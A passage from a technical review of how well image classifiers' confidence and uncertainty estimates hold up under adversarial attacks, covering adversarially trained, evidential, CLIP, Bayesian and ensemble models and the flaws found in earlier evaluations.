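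Grabinski and colleagues report a mean ECE of 0.19 on clean images and 0.27 under PGD for robust CIFAR-10 networks, against 0.67 and 0.68 for standard ones. The clean figure of 0.67 can't be the usual binned ECE, because confidence can't exceed 1 and so an overconfident network with 95% accuracy has an ECE of at most 0.05. Their general definition raises the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin to a power before averaging. A high power gives a value close to the largest gap in any bin, which may explain the 0.67. The finding that robust networks are better calibrated under PGD is credible, but the sizes of these values aren't comparable with ECE values from other papers. On clean data, Grabinski and colleagues note that robust networks are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated.

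The comparison doesn't isolate adversarial training either. Some of the robust networks were trained on extra data, but their standard counterparts were not. Architecture also affected confidence. Networks of two unusual designs had very low confidence with or without adversarial training. One design normalises its internal features, and the other is an ensemble of three pretrained networks.

Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, looked at individual images instead. As Grabinski and colleagues summarise it, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on standard networks and found that the images it fooled most easily were also badly calibrated. This suggests that attacks have a use apart from defence, which is to identify clean predictions that deserve less confidence because a small change to the image would make them wrong. Qin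 and colleagues used this finding in a training method called adaptive label smoothing. With ten classes, ordinary label smoothing might lower the target for the true class from 1 to 0.91 and give each of the other classes 0.01. The adaptive version softens the target more for images that are easier to attack.

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) changed the targets of the perturbed images. Standard adversarial training asks for the true class everywhere in the ball. Stutz and colleagues ask for it only at the clean input and let the target fade to equal probabilities as the perturbation grows:

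target = λ · (true class) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

The weight λ falls from 1 at the clean image to 0 at the edge of the budget. If it fell linearly, a ten-class network would learn to give the true class a probability of 0.55 halfway out and 0.10 at the edge. The system then rejects any input whose confidence is below a threshold. The network is meant to extrapolate this decline and so also lose confidence under attacks not used in training.

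Robust accuracy without rejection understates the performance of such a network, because it counts a wrong answer at 0.1 confidence the same as one at 0.99. But the design also teaches the network to lose confidence whenever someone perturbs the input, which helps an attacker who wants legitimate inputs rejected.

### Recalibrating on clean or on attacked data

Adversarially trained networks can be underconfident on clean images and overconfident on attacked ones. Temperature scaling with a single temperature can't correct both errors, because it would have to raise confidence on the clean images and lower it on the attacked ones.

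Suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.70 on every clean image and is right on 85% of them. On every attacked image its confidence is 0.60, and it is right on 55% of them. The table shows the effect of fitting the temperature by minimising NLL on clean images, on attacked images, or on an equal mixture of the two.

| Temperature | Clean confidence | Clean ECE | Clean NLL | Attacked confidence | Attacked ECE | Attacked NLL |
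|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.484 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.693 |
| 0.49 (clean) | 0.85 | 0 | 0.423 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.735 |
| 2.02 (attacked) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.568 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.688 |
| 0.62 (mixture) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.432 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.713 |

Fitting the temperature on either clean or attacked images calibrates the model perfectly on those images but worsens its calibration on the other kind. Fitting on clean images triples the ECE on attacked images, and fitting on attacked images raises the clean ECE from 0.15 to 0.25. Fitting on a mixture gives results in between, but the temperature then depends on the share of attacked images in the fitting set, and in use the attacker decides that share.

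A robust network has one advantage if it still classifies more than half of the attacked images correctly, because the best temperature is then finite, as in the example, and doesn't turn every answer into a uniform guess.

With two classes, changing the temperature doesn't alter the signs of the loss gradient, so PGD would find the same perturbations. With more classes, the temperature changes how much weight the attack gives the leading wrong class. The attack may then find different images, so anyone testing a recalibrated network should rerun the attack.

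### Robust accuracy and the ranking of errors

A user who wants to reject doubtful answers needs the classifier to be less certain when it is wrong than when it is right. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tests whether adversarial training provides this. The benchmark covers CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two architectures (the large WideResNet-34-10 and the smaller PreActResNet-18) and four kinds of data augmentation, with three training runs for each setting. The main attack is AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

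Their main measure is the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), which they take from Traub and colleagues (2024). Unlike selective risk, generalised risk divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs, so it is the probability that an input gets an answer and the answer is wrong. If the most confident of 1,000 answers is wrong, selective risk starts at 1, but generalised risk starts at 0.001. AUGRC is therefore less sensitive to a few confident mistakes.

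AUGRC splits neatly into an accuracy part and a ranking part. Let a be the accuracy and e = 1 − a the error rate. If the ranking is perfect, all errors come last and the area is e²/2. Every pair in which a wrong answer ranks above a right one adds a little more, and altogether

AUGRC = e²/2 + a · e · (1 − AUROC)

Here AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. At 80% accuracy, AUGRC is 0.02 for a perfect ranking, 0.10 for a random one and 0.18 for the worst possible.

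Sournac and colleagues compare EV-AT, the method they propose, with six earlier training methods. AT is the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES combines a loss on clean images with a penalty for any change in the output under attack. IKL-AT uses a modified KL divergence for that penalty, and TRADES-EMFF adds a component that merges evidence from several sets of features. The suffix AWP means training also perturbs the network's weights. These are the CIFAR-10 results for the larger architecture, averaged over the four augmentations, with AUGRC multiplied by 100. The accuracy column gives the mean of clean and robust accuracy.

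| Method | Average accuracy (%) | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, AutoAttack | AUGRC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 68.05 | 3.17 | 12.53 | 7.85 |
| AT-AWP | 68.07 | 3.78 | 12.27 | 8.02 |
| TRADES | 68.53 | 3.55 | 13.43 | 8.49 |
| TRADES-AWP | 70.29 | 3.59 | 11.76 | 7.68 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 68.56 | 3.31 | 13.71 | 8.51 |
| IKL-AT | 69.90 | 4.16 | 11.83 | 8.00 |
| EV-AT | 71.84 | 2.47 | 10.57 | 6.52 |

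IKL-AT has higher average accuracy than plain adversarial training (69.90 vs. 68.05) but a worse average AUGRC (8.00 vs. 7.85). Sournac and colleagues take this as a sign that gains in robustness can worsen the uncertainty ranking under attack.

IKL-AT's deficit on the average comes entirely from clean images. Under AutoAttack, its AUGRC is lower than plain adversarial training's with all four augmentations. Its ranking under attack is worse, with an AUROC of about 92% against 97%, which raises the ranking part of AUGRC from about 0.8 to 2.1. But it makes fewer errors, so the accuracy part falls by more, from about 11.7 to 9.8. The reversal on the average is also limited to two of the four augmentations. For the same architecture on CIFAR-100, it doesn't appear with basic augmentation, where IKL-AT has an average AUGRC of 17.52 against 19.27 for plain adversarial training, or with two of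 the other augmentations.

Even so, the benchmark supports the weaker claim that robust accuracy alone isn't enough to judge how well a network ranks its errors. Among networks trained with AugMix, a user who tolerates a 5% risk of error could accept answers on only 26% of attacked images with TRADES-AWP, 23% with IKL-AT and 18% with TRADES-EMFF.

The choice of attack also affects these scores. AutoAttack fools the model on more images than 100-step PGD, yet IKL-AT's AUGRC with one augmentation (Cutout) is better under AutoAttack, at 12.14 against 14.06. This is likely because AutoAttack's standard code returns the original image when all its attacks fail. Predictions that stay correct therefore keep their clean confidence, whereas PGD lowers it. This may also partly explain the very high AUROC values under AutoAttack.

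### Training the amount of evidence

EV-AT, short for Evidential Adversarial Training, makes the network output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability vectors. The network assigns each class an amount of evidence, which can't be negative. Then

α_k = 1 + evidence for class k, S = Σ_k α_k, p_k = α_k / S

The α_k are the Dirichlet's parameters, and the p_k are its mean, which serves as the prediction. Parameters of 8, 1 and 1 give probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Parameters of 80, 10 and 10 give the same probabilities, but their sum S is 100 instead of 10, so the distribution is much more tightly concentrated around those probabilities. An ordinary softmax doesn't distinguish the two cases.

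Training minimises

L(α, y) + λ · D(ln α, ln α′)

where α comes from the clean image and α′ from the perturbed one. L rewards evidence for the true class and penalises evidence for the others. D is the same divergence that IKL-AT uses, now applied to the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters. The training attack maximises D, so it searches for any large change in the evidence, whether or not the label changes. Sournac and colleagues prove that if no ln α_k moves by more than ρ, no predicted probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1, that is 22%.

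On CIFAR-10, EV-AT reached an average accuracy of 71.84 and an average AUGRC of 6.52, compared with 70.29 and 7.68 for TRADES-AWP, the best earlier method on both measures. IKL-AT is the most informative comparison because it shares EV-AT's divergence, weight perturbation and most training settings. When both used AugMix, EV-AT had higher accuracy (71.52 against 69.11) and lower AUGRC (6.75 against 8.46), so the evidential output seems to be responsible for much of the gain.

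In ablation tests, removing the weight perturbation raised AUGRC to 8.21, slightly worse than the 7.93 from plain adversarial training with the same augmentation. Without the penalty D, average accuracy collapsed to 20.11. The evidence-seeking attack seems unnecessary, because training against an ordinary cross-entropy attack gave a better AUGRC (6.38 versus 6.67) at nearly the same accuracy.

EV-AT's advantage over TRADES-AWP was smaller when every method used predictive entropy as its rejection score and the attack was 100-step PGD. Average AUGRC with Cutout was 7.99 for EV-AT and 8.49 for TRADES-AWP, compared with 6.53 and 7.37 in the main results. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, IKL-AT did better than EV-AT, with higher average accuracy (47.93 against 46.93) and lower AUGRC (17.52 against 18.02).

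None of these figures measures calibration, because AUGRC depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, and a network can rank its errors perfectly and still have a poor ECE. Sournac and colleagues report neither ECE nor NLL, so their benchmark doesn't show whether EV-AT is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. All of their test attacks also target the label. An attack on the entropy would be a harder test of a method meant to protect uncertainty.

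### Fine-tuning CLIP

Lu and colleagues, who found that attacks often make CLIP less uncertain, use a similar idea to repair it. They fine-tune only the part of CLIP that processes images and leave the text part as it was. CLIP's score for each class is a cosine similarity, which Lu and colleagues turn into a Dirichlet parameter:

α_k = exp((similarity_k + 1) / 0.07)

Every α_k is at least 1, since a cosine can't be below −1. The training objective is

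cross-entropy on the attacked image + λ · KL(Dir(α′) ‖ Dir(α))

where α′ again comes from the attacked image. The cross-entropy term pulls that image towards its true class. The KL term keeps its whole Dirichlet close to that of the clean image, including the similarities to other classes. An attacked wolf should still look somewhat like a dog, and the total evidence should stay about the same.

The direction of the KL divergence strongly affected accuracy. In a test with a perturbation budget of 1/255, averaged over 16 data sets, cross-entropy alone gave 43.8% clean accuracy and 28.7% under AutoAttack. Adding the KL term as written raised these to 54.2% and 30.6%, while swapping its two arguments lowered them to 36.7% and 24.4%. Matching ordinary softmax probabilities instead of Dirichlets helped only slightly.

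At the larger budget of 2/255, the method's average accuracy under AutoAttack was 20.67%, compared with 19.48% for TeCoA, an earlier method that trains with the cross-entropy term alone. The lead in clean accuracy was much larger, 45.21% against 36.72%. PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, pulls down the robust average. TeCoA scores 49% on it under attack and 50% without an attack, no better than always giving the same answer. Leaving PCAM out doubles the lead under attack, from 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the method scored only 3.76%, against TeCoA's 11.36%. Lu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's clean similarities are too unreliable on such images to be worth preserving.

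Lu and colleagues plot ECE under the same attack without printing the values, and describe their method's ECE as lower than that of the existing methods. Their method also scored better at detecting errors from uncertainty. The ECE result needs some caution because accuracy is so low. If a model is right on a fifth of its inputs, an average confidence of about 0.2 closes most of the gap between confidence and accuracy, even if that confidence doesn't help to pick out the right answers. Grabinski and colleagues warn that ECE is hard to interpret for any model with an accuracy below 50%, and every method in this comparison is well below that. Lu and colleagues also ran only the two PGD components of AutoAttack, so the full ensemble might lower the robust accuracies further.

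## Do Bayesian networks and ensembles become uncertain on attacked inputs?

Some researchers hoped that a model which averages over many plausible networks would become uncertain on attacked inputs even without adversarial training.

Natural photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and researchers call this part the data manifold. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, suggest that adversarial images lie off the manifold, where the training data hardly constrain a network's output. If so, networks that agree on the training data might disagree about an attacked image, which would reveal the attack.

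A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over the weights. The training data turn this into a posterior distribution, which favours weights that fit the data well. The model's prediction is the average of the probabilities from networks drawn from the posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples whose distribution converges to the posterior, but it is too slow for large networks. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, and Monte Carlo dropout is a version of this that needs less computation. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights, and it has no prior.

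### Splitting the entropy

With several networks, we can split the predictive entropy into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + mutual information

The first part, the expected entropy, is high when the individual networks are unsure, for example because the image is ambiguous. The second part is the mutual information between the label and the weights, and it measures how much the networks disagree. Here are three pairs of networks on a two-class problem:

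| The two predictions | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0.99) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same predictive entropy, but only the pair in the first row disagrees. Smith and Gal therefore prefer mutual information for detecting attacks. An unaltered handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 has high entropy, so an entropy threshold would wrongly flag it as an attack.

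But Smith and Gal point out that mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, because the expected entropy is never negative. If an attack makes the average prediction 99% confident in the wrong one of two classes, mutual information is at most 0.056 nats. An attack that causes a confident error therefore also makes the networks agree.

Averaging the networks' predictions improves the NLL whether or not it helps to detect attacked inputs. If the first class is the true one, the networks in the first row have NLLs of 0.105 and 2.303. The mean of these is 1.204, but the averaged prediction has an NLL of 0.693. Because −ln p is convex, the NLL of the averaged prediction never exceeds the average NLL of the members. An ensemble can therefore have a better NLL under attack than its members do on average and still be wrong just as often.

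### The early evidence

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained deep ensembles with NLL as the loss. On ImageNet, going from one network to ten lowered the NLL from 0.959 to 0.789 and the error rate from 22.2% to 18.7%. They also trained some ensembles partly on FGSM examples, perturbed by 1% of the input range, to smooth the predictions around each training image. Training on these examples improved accuracy, NLL and the Brier score on MNIST at every ensemble size. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it helped a single network slightly and larger ensembles less.

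When ensembles trained on digits were tested on letters, their predictive entropy rose with the number of networks, much faster than under Monte Carlo dropout. The letters were clean images from unfamiliar classes, and nobody had optimised them to fool the ensemble. Under Galil and El-Yaniv's later confidence attack, ten networks did hardly better than one at the larger perturbation budget.

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) tested attacked inputs directly in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, running FGSM against four kinds of approximate Bayesian network on MNIST. Accuracy fell quickly as ε grew, but predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio (the share of sampled networks whose prediction differs from the most common one) rose well above their values on clean images. Random noise affected uncertainty in a similar way, and they concluded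 that Bayesian networks could help to detect adversarial examples. But FGSM takes only one step, and a stronger attack may push an image well past the point where classes are tied and entropy is highest.

Smith and Gal tried stronger attacks on larger images. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet, added dropout and a new final layer, and fine-tuned it to tell cats from dogs. The table gives the AUROC for separating attacked images from a mixture of clean and randomly noisy ones, when the attacks could change each pixel by at most 5 brightness levels out of 255. The momentum method refines the basic iterative method, which is closely related to PGD.

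| Attack | Entropy, no dropout at test time | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Basic iterative | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Momentum iterative | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |

Under the iterative attacks, the dropout network's entropy was higher on the attacked image in only 5% to 7% of pairs, so the network was usually more certain about the attacked image. Mutual information did better than chance but was far from reliable.

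On MNIST, Smith and Gal found regions where a dropout network was confident about images that were essentially nonsense, and they didn't claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence. They suspected that dropout explores only one of many groups of plausible networks. A small ensemble of dropout networks removed some of these regions of misplaced confidence.

### Why the gradients might cancel

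Suppose the training data lie on a line and two networks both give the true class a logit lead of 3 everywhere on it. An attacker moves an input off the line, which raises one network's lead to 9 and lowers the other's to −3. The networks now give the true class probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.047. The average is 0.52, so the averaged model still classifies the input correctly, and mutual information rises from zero to 0.60. Moving the input the same distance in the opposite direction swaps the two networks' leads. The averaged model behaves as the hypothesis predicts, although an attacker could fool either network alone.

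Now suppose both networks' leads fall, to −3 and −5. The average probability of the true class is 0.027 and mutual information is about 0.01, so the model is confidently wrong. Averaging keeps the predicted label correct only if the networks' errors off the data manifold point in opposing directions.

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) argues that Bayesian neural networks are robust to these attacks in the limit of unlimited data and very large networks. A fully trained network then has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold, so the gradient of its loss can only point off the manifold. For every such network there is another that fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. If the prior favours neither, both get the same posterior weight and the average gradient is zero, so FGSM and PGD cannot use it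 to choose a perturbation.

A later paper by the same group, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), describes the cancellation in the first paper as a conjecture and proves a version of it. The proof covers infinitely wide networks, which behave like Gaussian processes, and assumes a flat data manifold. Only the average gradient vanishes, so the individual networks can remain vulnerable. Some cancellation also occurs in small networks. In a two-dimensional example with data on a line, the average slope off the line was between 0.013 and 0.048 for HMC networks with 512 hidden units, against 0.123 for an ordinary network of the same size.

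The theorem is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem. It concerns the gradient on the data manifold, but PGD can start from a random point off the manifold, where the gradient need not vanish. As Carbone and colleagues acknowledge, FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient can guide the attack if its sign is meaningful.

They therefore tested real attacks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. As a control, they changed every pixel by ε = 0.1 in a random direction. The table gives accuracy on 500 images, in per cent.

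| Data and inference method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

Random noise did more damage than either attack in three of the four rows, and Carbone and colleagues took this to confirm that the gradients had vanished. But the random perturbations lie within the same budget, so the HMC network's robust accuracy on MNIST was at most 85%, not 97%. An attack that does less damage than random noise has failed to find the worst perturbation within the budget, and a programming error could cause that as easily as a cancelling gradient.

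In the second paper's new experiments, PGD at ε = 0.1 on MNIST failed on 86.4% of images against an HMC network and on 33.4% against an ordinary one. Bortolussi and colleagues also found that ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the model, worked less well on the Bayesian networks. This is some evidence that PGD's failures were not simply a gradient problem, but ZOO also depends on small differences between outputs and would work poorly if the outputs were numerically flat.

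### The loss of the average and the average of the losses

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind several of these claims and concluded that the attacks had been too weak. One problem was the quantity that the attacks maximised. If M sampled networks give the true class probabilities p_1, …, p_M, an attacker could maximise either of these:

loss of the average = −ln[(1/M) Σ p_i]

average of the losses = −(1/M) Σ ln p_i

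The model predicts with the averaged probabilities, so the attack should maximize the loss computed from them. Maximizing the average of the networks' individual losses can favor an image that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose an attack on ten two-class networks can produce either of two images. On image A, nine networks give the true class a probability of 0.9 and one gives it a billionth. On image B, all ten give it 0.4.

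| | Average probability of true class | Averaged model's prediction | Loss of the average | Average of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.81 | Right | 0.21 | 2.17 |
| Image B | 0.40 | Wrong | 0.92 | 0.92 |

An attacker who maximises the average of the losses chooses A, which leaves the prediction correct.

The gradients show the same problem. Rawat and colleagues, who had already attacked the averaged prediction, show that the gradient of its loss is a weighted average of the networks' own loss gradients. Each network's weight is proportional to p_i, the probability it gives the true class, so networks that the attack has already fooled get little weight. Suppose one of two networks still gives the true class 0.9 and the other gives it 0.001. With two classes, the gradient of each network's loss with respect to the difference between its two logits has size 1 − p_i. Averaging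 the two losses puts 91% of the total gradient size on the network that is already wrong, while taking the loss of the averaged prediction puts 99% on the one that is still right.

### Errors in the earlier code

The code for Carbone and colleagues' experiments averaged the gradients of the separate losses. Many logits were so large that the computation overflowed and returned gradients of exactly zero. The code also applied the softmax twice, because a standard attack program expects logits and the Bayesian model had supplied probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, so the loss stays between 1.46 and 2.46 however wrong the model is.

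Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, and tested the resulting images on the original, unscaled network. PGD cut accuracy on MNIST to 2.2% for HMC and 0.07% for variational inference, where the original paper had reported 97.0% and 93.8%. Some of the drop must come from the larger attack budget, which was 0.3 in the new attack and 0.1 in the original.

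They found the double softmax and two further errors in Smith and Gal's code. The network's normalisation layers were still in training mode, so they used statistics from each batch of test images. Since the clean, noisy and attacked images were processed in separate batches, the detector may have used these statistics to tell them apart. The code also clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although their pixels ran from 0 to 255. The clipping made the noisy images nearly identical and their mutual information very low, so the attacked images looked unusual by comparison. After the corrections, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer raised accuracy, and mutual information had no advantage over total entropy.

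A third claim was about a training penalty that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021. Their attack used a single randomly chosen network instead of the average. Its step size was also at least 10,000 for a budget of 0.3 or less, so every step jumped from one corner of the ball to another. Fixing these errors lowered PGD accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.16 from 11.4% to 4.2%.

### Labels, attacked inputs and unfamiliar inputs

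Feng and colleagues then trained their own models with four inference methods: HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, ordinary variational inference over the weights, and function-space variational inference, which works with the functions the weights produce. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. HMC was too slow for the ResNet. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the model and could sample from its posterior.

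Feng and colleagues tested whether the models still classified attacked images correctly, whether high entropy could be used to detect attacked images, and whether it could be used to detect unfamiliar kinds of images, such as house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 model. For the two detection tasks, half of the test images were ordinary and half were attacked or unfamiliar. The model rejected the images with the highest entropy first, and they averaged its accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

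Suppose every ordinary image gets the right label and every other image the wrong one. If the model rejects the bad half first, its accuracy after rejecting a share r is 0.5/(1 − r) until it reaches 100%, and the average is (1 + ln 2)/2, or 84.7%. Rejecting at random gives 50%, and rejecting the ordinary images first gives 15.3%. (Feng and colleagues give limits of 87.5% and 12.5%, which treat these curves as straight lines.)

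The two-stage attack PGD+ tries to fool the detector by taking 40 steps to change the label and then another 40 to lower the entropy. Neither stage needs the true label. For unfamiliar images, PGD only had to lower the entropy. All results are percentages.

| Data | Method | Accuracy under PGD | Detecting attacked images (PGD+) | Detecting unfamiliar images (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 0.57 | 60.16 | 47.16 |
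| | Dropout | 0.52 | 27.33 | 20.01 |
| | Variational | 0.64 | 20.28 | 18.03 |
| | Function-space | 0.60 | 17.52 | 15.45 |
| | Ordinary network | 1.10 | | |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 6.73 | 41.30 | 45.14 |
| | Dropout | 5.37 | 28.89 | 21.40 |
| | Variational | 5.50 | 24.92 | 16.81 |
| | Function-space | 5.45 | 24.17 | 15.15 |
| | Ordinary network | 8.02 | | |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 4.23 | 19.73 | 15.31 |
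| | Variational | 5.25 | 19.89 | 15.33 |
| | Function-space | 5.18 | 20.09 | 15.24 |
| | Ordinary network | 4.74 | | |

No Bayesian method was usefully better than an ordinary network at keeping the predicted label correct under attack. Feng and colleagues also found no marked advantage at smaller perturbation budgets, although accuracy there varied a lot with the training settings.

Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 models scored between 77% and 81% at detecting unfamiliar images, which were pictures of house numbers. A small change to those pictures lowered the scores to the worst possible value. A user who filtered out inputs by entropy would have rejected nearly all the real CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers.

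PGD defeated most of the detectors even when it attacked only the label. With dropout on MNIST, the detection score was 83.3% under FGSM, 24.6% under PGD and 27.3% under PGD+. FGSM didn't push entropy below its level on clean images, which explains how Rawat and colleagues could see uncertainty rise even though the detectors fail against stronger attacks.

The NLL on the images that the models didn't reject, averaged over the same rejection rates, shows how confident the errors were. For dropout on MNIST, it was 0.00 on clean images, 1.70 with FGSM and 10.03 with PGD+. The PGD+ value is far worse than a uniform guess would give.

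HMC is a partial exception to the conclusion that every method failed. Its NLL under PGD+ was only 4.45, and its detection score of 60% on MNIST is better than chance. A more accurate posterior may preserve some useful disagreement. But Feng and colleagues trained the HMC network on only 10,000 images to save memory, and its clean NLL was 0.20, while the other methods' was close to zero. Some of its apparent advantage may therefore come from lower confidence on all inputs. Its detection score on Fashion-MNIST was below chance, and these experiments don't show how HMC would behave on a large network.

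### Other models of uncertainty

Gaussian processes and Dirichlet models have similar weaknesses. Feng and colleagues credit Grosse and colleagues (2018) with the first successful attack on Bayesian detection of adversarial examples. That attack targeted both the accuracy and uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier, whereas Bradshaw and colleagues had attacked only the predicted labels of their own Gaussian-process hybrid. The result also matters for theory because infinitely wide Bayesian networks are Gaussian processes.

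Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) attacked models that output a Dirichlet distribution, as EV-AT does, and broke both the models' accuracy and their ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Zeng and colleagues (2022) broke the uncertainty estimates that deep ensembles assign to unfamiliar inputs. An attacker can therefore control how much uncertainty a model reports, even when the model represents uncertainty explicitly.

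### Combining Bayesian methods with adversarial training

All of this evidence is about inherent robustness, the robustness a model gets from averaging alone. Averaging might still help a model that also trains on attacked inputs. Feng and colleagues left that question open and reviewed the few attempts to answer it.

Liu and colleagues combined Bayesian networks with adversarial training in a 2018 method called Adv-BNN. A year later, Zimmermann found that its robustness dropped significantly when the attack averaged gradients over the sampled networks. The remaining robustness might have come entirely from the adversarial training. Uchendu and colleagues (2021) reported small gains in robustness from a similar combination.

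Doan and colleagues (2022) found that direct adversarial training can make the posterior collapse, so that all the sampled networks become nearly the same. Mutual information is then close to zero on every input, because the networks no longer show the disagreement that was supposed to expose an attack. To prevent the collapse, they proposed a training objective that rewards information gain.

Feng and colleagues object that such methods are no longer proper Bayesian inference, because they replace the training data with attacked copies and so approximate the posterior for a different problem. That matters to someone who wants to interpret the distribution over weights as a posterior, but a user who only needs reliable probabilities may not care. Their other objection, that these studies measured accuracy under attack but not uncertainty, is more serious in practice. A fair test would compare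 an adversarially trained ensemble with a single adversarially trained network of similar robust accuracy, attack both the averaged prediction and its entropy, and check which of the two better ranks its wrong predictions as more uncertain than its correct ones.

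## Can these measures detect an attack?

Neither NLL nor ECE can detect an attack when the input arrives, because both require the true label, which nobody knows yet. ECE also describes a set of predictions, so a few attacked inputs barely change it.

The formula for ECE limits how large the change can be. Let c_i be 1 if prediction i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p̂_i be its confidence. Multiplying each bin's gap by its share of the n predictions gives

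ECE = (1/n) Σ_m | Σ_(i in bin m) (c_i − p̂_i) |

Every term c_i − p̂_i lies between −1 and 1. When an attacker alters one input, its old term leaves one bin and its new term enters another, or the same one. Removing a term changes the absolute value of a bin's sum by at most 1, and so does adding one. ECE therefore moves by at most 2/n. An attacker who alters 1 input in 1,000 can move it by at most 0.002, however large the data set is. (The bound assumes that the edges of the bins stay fixed, which they do in ordinary ECE but not in AdaECE.)

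Chance variation easily hides a shift of this size. The truthful forecaster in the earlier example had an average ECE of about 0.02 on 1,000 inputs. That figure is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so reducing it to 0.002 would take about 100,000 labelled inputs.

There is no limit to how much a single input can add to the average NLL. If a classifier assigns a probability of one in a million to the true class of one input in 1,000, that input alone adds 0.014 to the average. But computing NLL requires the true label, and anyone who has the label can already see that the prediction was wrong.

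### Scores that need no label

A detector that works in real time has to use the model's output alone. The simplest rule flags an input when the confidence falls below a threshold. Another flags inputs with high predictive entropy. If the model is made of several networks, the detector can also flag high mutual information, which means that the networks disagree.

A threshold's true-positive rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the AUROC is the area under this curve. An AUROC near zero means attacked inputs nearly always look safer than clean ones.

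AUROC covers every threshold, including those with too many false alarms to be usable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) therefore recommends reporting at least the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. For example, the detector in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) had an AUROC of 0.715 under one attack on photographs of house numbers. At the threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, it caught only 2.4% of the attacked ones, whereas flagging images at random at the same rate would catch about 5%.

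Good calibration doesn't make a score good at detection. With two classes, the confidence after temperature scaling is

p̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where g is the gap between the two logits. For any temperature T, a larger gap means a higher confidence. A clean input with a gap of 4 and an attacked one with a gap of 2 have confidences of 0.982 and 0.881 at T = 1, and 0.731 and 0.622 at T = 4. NLL and ECE can change a great deal between the two temperatures, but the order of the inputs stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

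With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence. At T = 1, logits of 1, 0 and −10 give a lower confidence than logits of 1.8, 0 and 0 (0.731 against 0.752), but at T = 4 they give a higher one (0.543 against 0.440). However, the usual fitting procedure minimises NLL on clean data, which gives no reason to expect the new ranking to separate attacked inputs from clean ones any better.

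A badly calibrated model can have a perfect detection score. If its confidence is 0.999 on every clean input and 0.998 on every attacked one, the AUROC is 1. If all its predictions on the attacked inputs are wrong, its ECE on those inputs is 0.998.

### The best score depends on the attack

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, tested a whole family of uncertainty scores against two attacks. Each score starts from the cross-entropy between a prediction p and a stand-in q for the unknown true probabilities:

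total uncertainty = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

One way to split a classifier's uncertainty is to treat the entropy H(p) as aleatoric and the divergence KL(p‖q) as epistemic, where p is the prediction and q stands in for the true distribution. Both p and q can come from a single network, the average of an ensemble, or each network in turn, which makes nine combinations. Mutual information is the epistemic part when p is each network in turn and q is the ensemble average.

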